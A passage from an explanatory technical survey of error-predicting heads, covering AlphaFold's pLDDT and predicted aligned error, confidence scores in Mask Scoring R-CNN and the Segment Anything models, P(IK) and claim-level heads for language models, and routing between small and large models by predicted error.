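Shukla and Ahmed explain that such failures are uncommon in the test set, so fixing them hardly changes the average. A carmaker that needs its model to work in unusual situations might still prefer the new head. On the MPII poses, Yoo and Kweon's head beat random selection by 83.8% to 82.2%, but the new heads did no better than theirs.

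A more direct approach is to estimate how much each label would reduce the test loss. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) does this with selection rules built for particular losses. In a simple regression problem, averaged over 25 runs, the rule built for squared error reduced that error to 0.34, compared with 0.92 for random selection. A second rule, built for a weighted version of squared error, did worse than random selection on ordinary squared error, at 1.59. But its weighted error was 72, compared with 107 for the first rule and 343 for random selection.

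## Error-predicting heads in protein, segmentation and language models

The most widely used error-predicting heads predict a task metric, a score that users care about, rather than the loss that their main model trains on. For example, a language model trains on the log loss of the next token (a word or part of a word), but its users want to know whether an answer is correct.

A head trained with squared error still learns to output the mean of its target, so it estimates the expected value of whatever metric it is trained on. Such heads can also still learn too little from training errors and extrapolate badly to unfamiliar inputs. The earlier comparison with self-entropy does not apply directly, because it requires a main model that outputs probabilities for the thing being scored. A protein model that outputs only coordinates has no such probabilities, so the dilemma for networks with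 two heads hardly arises.

### AlphaFold's score for each residue

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that usually folds into a particular shape. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence. Its main training loss measures how far the predicted atoms are from the true ones. Its confidence head predicts a different quantity, the local distance difference test (lDDT), which scores each residue as follows:

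1. In the experimental structure, find the atoms within a fixed radius of the residue, usually 15 ångströms (Å). A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.
2. Compare the distances to these atoms in the predicted and experimental structures.
3. Compute the share of distances that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å.
4. Average the four shares.

If a residue has 20 neighbours, and 10, 15, 18 and 20 of the distances agree at the four tolerances, the shares are 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. The lDDT is their average, 0.79, or 79 on AlphaFold's scale of 0 to 100.

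The head is a small network that AlphaFold applies to each residue separately. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, the head takes the residue's embedding of 384 numbers and is trained to predict the lDDT measured against experimental structures. This prediction is called the pLDDT.

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, compared predicted and actual scores for 2.76 million residues in recent structures that AlphaFold had not trained on. The correlation was 0.73, and the best-fitting line was

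actual lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

A pLDDT of 90 corresponds to an average lDDT of about 89, and a pLDDT of 50 to about 50. The head is well calibrated on average, but its per-residue correlation of 0.73 with lDDT leaves nearly half of the variation between residues unexplained (1 − 0.73² = 0.47). Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 across 10,795 chains, so averaging over whole chains helps only a little.

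AlphaFold 2's head learned from the main model's errors on its own training structures, which Lahlou and colleagues warn against. The head's good calibration suggests that the main model still made informative errors on those structures. But the calibration test was not especially hard, because many recently solved proteins resemble older ones.

Biologists use two cut-offs. Above 70, the predicted backbone of the protein is generally correct. Above 90, the side chains that branch off it usually point the right way too, with the first angle correct about 80% of the time. Across all human proteins, 58% of residues score above 70 and 36% above 90.

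### What a low score means

A low pLDDT can mean that AlphaFold failed to find a region's shape, or that the region has no fixed shape. Many protein regions are disordered, which means that they keep moving in solution. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested pLDDT as a detector of disorder and measured an AUROC of 0.897, competitive with the best specialised method. A separate AlphaFold head, trained to predict whether an experiment would show a residue's position, reached 0.921.

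About a third of the residues in the human proteome have predicted positions that score below 70, and an earlier study estimated that 37% to 50% of residues are disordered. Disorder could therefore account for most of the low scores, but not all. In one example, AlphaFold gave a low score to a long stretch that touches another protein, although an experiment had found a definite structure there. AlphaFold's prediction for that stretch was mostly wrong. As with other loss-predicting heads, the score alone does not distinguish an ambiguous target from one the model has not learned to predict.

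### Errors between distant parts

A high pLDDT is also weak evidence that a protein's overall shape is right. Many proteins consist of several domains, compact parts that fold independently. If AlphaFold predicts two domains perfectly but puts them at the wrong angle to each other, nearly all the short distances are still right and the lDDT stays high. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* therefore recommends pLDDT for judging confidence within a single domain.

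A second output, the predicted aligned error (PAE), covers the relative positions. For residues i and j, it is the expected error at j, in ångströms, after lining up the predicted and true structures at i. AlphaFold 2 computes it with a single linear layer on its pair representation, which stores a vector for every pair of residues. The layer predicts a whole distribution of errors for each pair, so AlphaFold can also compute the expected value of another metric, the template modelling score (TM-score):

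pTM = max over i of (1/N) Σⱼ E[ 1 / (1 + (eᵢⱼ/d₀)²) ]

N is the number of residues, eᵢⱼ is the error at residue j after alignment at residue i, and d₀ is a distance that grows with the length of the protein and is about 5.9 Å for 250 residues. Suppose a protein of that length has two equal domains, and aligning either one leaves errors of 2 Å within it and 12 Å in the other. The terms are then about 0.90 and 0.19, which average to a pTM of only 0.54, although the pLDDT could be above 90 throughout.

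The correlation between pTM and the actual TM-score was 0.85 across the same 10,795 chains. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues measured 0.84 on 151 long chains without a close match among known structures, which is good evidence that the score works for less familiar proteins.

Some of the long chains had a high pTM but a poor actual score. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues consider some to be real failures, but others, including the most overconfident one, look like plausible alternative shapes of the same protein. The head learns to predict agreement with an experimental structure, which usually captures one of the shapes a protein can take. A confident prediction can therefore be wrong about the shape the user needs even if it would match a different experiment.

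### AlphaFold 3 and choosing among candidates

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended the method to complexes that can include DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise over many steps. Its training covers single steps, so there is no finished structure whose error a head could learn to predict. They solved this with a "mini-rollout":

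1. Generate a complete structure during training, using larger steps than normal to save time.
2. Match any identical chains or molecules to their counterparts in the true structure.
3. Measure the errors.
4. Train the confidence head to predict them from the pair representation.

The head outputs pLDDT for each atom, the PAE, and the expected error in the distance between each pair. It is trained on errors from a faster process than the one people later use, but Abramson and colleagues found that the scores tracked accuracy well on recent structures. They did not remove proteins similar to the training data from that test, so the test does not measure how well the scores track accuracy on new kinds of protein.

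AlphaFold 3 normally generates 25 candidate structures and uses the head's scores to choose one. For antibodies bound to their targets, the chosen structure kept improving as the number of random starting points rose from 5 to 1,000. So the scores must distinguish good candidates from bad ones for the same molecule, which is harder than telling easy molecules from difficult ones.

The ranking also uses fixed rules. Some small molecules come in mirror-image forms, and AlphaFold 3 sometimes outputs the wrong one. In a test on 428 complexes of a protein and a small molecule, Abramson and colleagues divided a candidate structure's ranking score by 100 if the structure had this error or overlapping atoms. Even so, 4.4% of the chosen structures contained a mirror-image error. A rule can check for this error exactly from the coordinates, so a learned score isn't needed for it.

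AlphaFold 3 also tends to predict ordered structure in disordered regions, though the head usually gives those regions very low confidence. A wrong overall shape may be harder to detect. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when certain drugs bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. The two shapes differ mainly in the distance between two domains, so a high pLDDT would not be evidence that the predicted shape is right.

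### Predicting the overlap of a mask

The usual measure of quality in image segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

A segmentation model outputs a probability for each pixel, but these probabilities do not determine the expected IoU. Suppose the predicted mask covers a person, whose 100 pixels certainly belong to the object, but leaves out a backpack of another 100 pixels, each with a 40% chance of belonging. If the backpack belongs as a whole or not at all, the IoU is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.8. If each backpack pixel belonged independently, about 40 of them would, and the IoU would be about 100/140 = 0.71. The pixel probabilities are the same in both cases, so a head that has access to the whole object can add information.

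*Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) introduced an error-predicting head for a model that finds and outlines objects of known classes. The head takes the object's features and the predicted mask, and predicts the mask's intersection over union (IoU) with the true mask. The model then multiplies the predicted IoU by its class probability to score the object. An object with a class probability of 0.95 and a predicted IoU of 0.6 scores 0.57, so it ranks below an object with a class probability of 0.8 and a predicted IoU of 0.9, which scores 0.72.

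In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) used a similar head in the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user points to. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM outputs three masks, and a small head predicts the IoU of each. The head takes its features from an extra token that passes through the same decoder as the masks. The researchers trained the head with a squared-error loss, along with the rest of the model. SAM normally returns the mask with the highest predicted IoU.

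"Segment Anything" tested SAM on 23 data sets with one click per object. Using the mask that the head ranked first, SAM had a higher average IoU than the best earlier method on 16 of them. Using the mask that best matched the true one, it had a higher average on all 23. The head's choices therefore lowered the results noticeably, though some of the masks counted as wrong were valid outlines of a different object.

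### Filtering a billion masks

Mintun and colleagues also used the head to build a data set of 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images, without people checking each one:

1. Prompt SAM with a grid of 32 × 32 points on the image, and with grids of 16 × 16 or 8 × 8 points on 20 zoomed-in crops, which gives about 9,200 candidate masks in all.
2. Discard masks with a predicted IoU below 88%.
3. Discard masks that change noticeably when the threshold on the pixel probabilities moves slightly up or down.
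4. Where candidates from the same crop overlap heavily, keep the one with the highest predicted IoU.
5. Discard masks that cover nearly the whole image.

About 100 masks per image remained. To check their quality, professional annotators corrected every mask in 500 images. For 94% of the masks, the original and corrected versions had an IoU above 90%. This figure probably overstates the masks' quality somewhat, because the annotators started from SAM's masks instead of drawing their own. The check also tested the whole procedure, and Mintun and colleagues do not report how much the predicted IoU contributed.

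Filtering masks and choosing between them require slightly different scores. Suppose SAM outlines the shirt well, and 60% of people who click there mean the shirt, while the rest mean the person. The mask's IoU is 0.95 for the first group and 0.3 for the second, so its expected IoU is 0.69. This is the right score for guessing what a user wants. But a filter with a threshold of 0.88 would discard the mask, even though it outlines a real object well. For building a data set, the better score is the IoU given that the shirt is the intended object, which is 0.95.

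The successor model *SAM 2* (2024) trains its head on the IoU of all three masks, so that it learns more about when a mask is bad. It also replaces squared error with absolute error, which moves the head's predictions toward the median instead of the mean (see the first section). For the shirt, the median is 0.95 and the mean is 0.69. The paper reports that the change helped, but a user who needs the expected IoU can check the scores on labelled images.

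### A second head on the same features

Kaiser, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2025) tested the built-in scores of the SAM 2 models in *UncertainSAM*. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the correlation between the built-in score and the true IoU was only 0.49 for the largest model. They then trained a new three-layer head on the frozen model with squared error, which raised the correlation to 0.71. The average entropy of the pixel probabilities, with its sign reversed because high entropy means a poor mask, had a correlation of 0.30.

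The new head also reads the token from which SAM computes the mask, while the built-in one reads only the IoU token. Kaiser and colleagues attribute the new head's advantage to this extra input, the separate training and a careful search for settings. They also trained it on COCO's own training images, which probably helped because it could learn what is labeled as an object in that data set.

Their other results support this explanation. They measured how well each score picks out the masks most in need of correction, on a scale where 100 is the best order and 0 the worst. The new head's score beat the built-in score by 8 to 17 points on four data sets where the head had trained on images from the same collection. On MOSE, where they used a head trained on another collection, its lead was only 3 points (92.8 against 89.5).

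Even so, SAM's features contain information that its built-in score doesn't reflect. Another head predicted how much IoU SAM loses by choosing the wrong one of its three masks. On COCO, this head scored 94.9 on the same scale, compared with 64.1 for the built-in score. Together, the new heads added only 0.004 seconds to the large model's 0.437 on a small graphics card, while running the model on five altered copies of the image took 2.19 seconds.

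### Scores and verifiers in SAM 3

In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) extended the model to find every object that matches a phrase, such as "striped cat". SAM 3 separately predicts whether the concept appears anywhere in the image and whether each candidate region matches it, then multiplies the two probabilities. This improved detection, but a mistake in the image-level probability affects every candidate. If SAM 3 gives the concept a 10% chance of appearing in the image, a region with a match probability of 0.9 scores only 0.09. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that SAM 3's features locate camouflaged objects and edges, but a low image-level probability suppresses the detections.

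To check masks for the training data, Carion and colleagues used a separate model instead of a head. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to judge a mask drawn on the picture as human annotators would. On mask quality, a single annotator agreed with the majority vote of the other annotators 75.0% of the time, and the model agreed with it 77.7% of the time. On whether the masks covered every matching object, the model scored 81.1% and the single annotator 81.8%. Such a verifier can detect mistakes that SAM 3's features do not reveal, but it needs far more computation than a small head, and this one was trained on more than 200 million examples.

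### Predicting whether a language model knows the answer

A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, but this isn't the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a model asked for the third US president writes "Jefferson" with probability 0.5, "Thomas Jefferson" with 0.4 and a wrong name with 0.1. Its answer is right 90% of the time, although no single wording has a probability above 0.5.

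*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained a head to predict the probability of a correct answer from the question alone. The paper calls this P(IK), for "I know". The training has four steps:

1. Sample 30 answers to each question from the language model.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer.
3. If 20 are right and 10 wrong, add the question to the training set 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with "don't know".
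4. Add a head with one output to the model, and train it on these labels by log loss, reading the output at the question's last token.

The best output for this question is 20/30, or 0.67, which is one minus the expected zero-one loss over the answers the model might give. With 30 samples, the standard error of the target is about 0.09, so the head's targets are much less noisy than the single losses that image heads are trained on.

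The training also changed the weights of the whole language model, so it produced a separate copy that predicts the original's success. This copy is more like DEUP's error predictor than a head on frozen features.

A high P(IK) does not always reflect knowledge. If someone asks for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks a number in that range at random is right about 75% of the time. P(IK) predicts success correctly here, and a user needs only that prediction to decide whether to rely on the answer.

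### Tests on new subjects

The main experiment used a model with 52 billion parameters and trained P(IK) only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A second version also trained on arithmetic, on LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and on writing short Python programs. Neither version trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The Brier score here covers only the probability of a correct answer, so a constant prediction of 0.5 scores at most 0.25.

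| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four subjects | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

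The GSM8K row is the only one where the second version was tested on a subject it had not trained on. The AUROC there rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so variety in the training questions helped. The GSM8K Brier scores are less informative, because the model got most of those problems wrong and predicting a low probability of a correct answer for every problem would score well.

Calibration transferred worse than ranking. The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to nearly everything and did worse than always predicting 0.5. It was mostly underconfident on new subjects, but the version trained on four subjects was overconfident on GSM8K. The direction of the error is therefore hard to guess, and anyone who uses such a score on a new subject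 needs some labelled questions to recalibrate it.

### Token probabilities, samples and stated confidence

An error-predicting head is less useful where the model's own probabilities are meaningful. The same 2022 paper found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where each answer has one fixed wording. Further training from human feedback made the probabilities far too extreme, but temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For a multiple-choice task, this correction is worth trying before training a head.

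Repeated sampling counts how often the model gives the same answer, even in different words. It needs no correctness labels, but each question takes many times the computation of a single answer, and a model can repeat the same mistake in all 30 samples. P(IK) learns from samples already marked correct or incorrect, so it can in principle recognise questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

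A model can also state its confidence in words. The paper describes early experiments in training the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage. This approach was meant to let a few examples in the prompt help the model adapt to new subjects, but it showed no major gain, and the rest of the paper uses the head.

Another approach is to ask the model whether a particular answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to "True". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved when the prompt included examples and when it also included five of the model's own sampled answers. The extra samples helped most with short answers and less with programs and long mathematical solutions. Unlike P(IK), this method scores a specific answer, so it can distinguish good and bad answers to the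 same question.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) trains heads to judge individual claims within a longer text. A biography might give a singer's birthplace correctly but list 20 Grammy Awards that the singer never won, and a single score for the whole text would not show which part to check. The heads attach to an already trained language model and leave its weights and output unchanged. The released heads cover several open models, including Llama and Gemma 2. They outperformed both other trained detectors and methods that need no training, including on kinds of prompts that were not in their training data.

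These heads did better against token probabilities than the probes described earlier, which roughly tied or lost. One likely reason is that an automatic system labelled the false claims, so the heads could be trained on far more text than people could check. Another likely reason is that a claim in a long text can be worded in many ways, which makes token probabilities a weaker baseline. The heads learn from the automatic labels, so if the system regularly misses some kind of false claim, they will learn to miss it too.

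### Routing by predicted error

Routing means sending easy inputs to a small model and hard ones to a larger model that needs more compute. A router should predict the gap between the two models' errors rather than the small model's error alone, because the large model may do no better on inputs where the small model does badly. Suppose the small and large models would reach an IoU of 0.50 and 0.52 on one image, and 0.80 and 0.95 on another. The small model's error is higher on the first image, but the large model is worth using only on the second.

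Kaiser and colleagues trained a head on the features of the SAM models to predict this gap directly. They ran the smallest model on every image, then replaced a growing share of its masks with the largest model's masks. The table shows how well each score works for choosing which masks to replace, on the same scale as before, where a random order gives about 50.

| Score used for routing | DAVIS | ADE20k | MOSE | COCO | SA-V |
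|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM's own predicted IoU | 64.3 | 52.9 | 68.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| Entropy of the pixel probabilities | 71.8 | 53.5 | 71.6 | 61.6 | 63.5 |
| Entropy of the average mask from four models | 73.5 | 57.7 | 75.6 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Predicted gap | 59.1 | 61.6 | 73.1 | 66.6 | 63.7 |

The predicted gap beat SAM's own score on four of the five data sets. Kaiser and colleagues attribute its worse result on DAVIS to the small number of training examples. Its lead over simple entropy was large only on ADE20k and COCO. Averaging four models often did best, but it requires running the large model on every image, which routing is supposed to avoid. All the scores are well below 100, so the gap between two models seems much harder to predict than the error of one.

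The same reasoning applies to language models. P(IK) is available before the model has written anything, so a router could skip generating the small model's answer. To predict how much the large model would improve on the small one, a company could sample answers from both and train a head on the difference in their success rates. The large model is worth paying for if the small one is right 50% of the time on a question and the large one 95%, but hardly worth it if the rates are 10% and 15%.

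Poor calibration on new subjects would then waste money or reduce accuracy. With a fixed threshold, a router based on the trivia version of P(IK) would have sent nearly all the LAMBADA questions to the large model, including those the small one could answer. An overconfident score, such as the broader version's on GSM8K, would keep too many hard problems on the small model.
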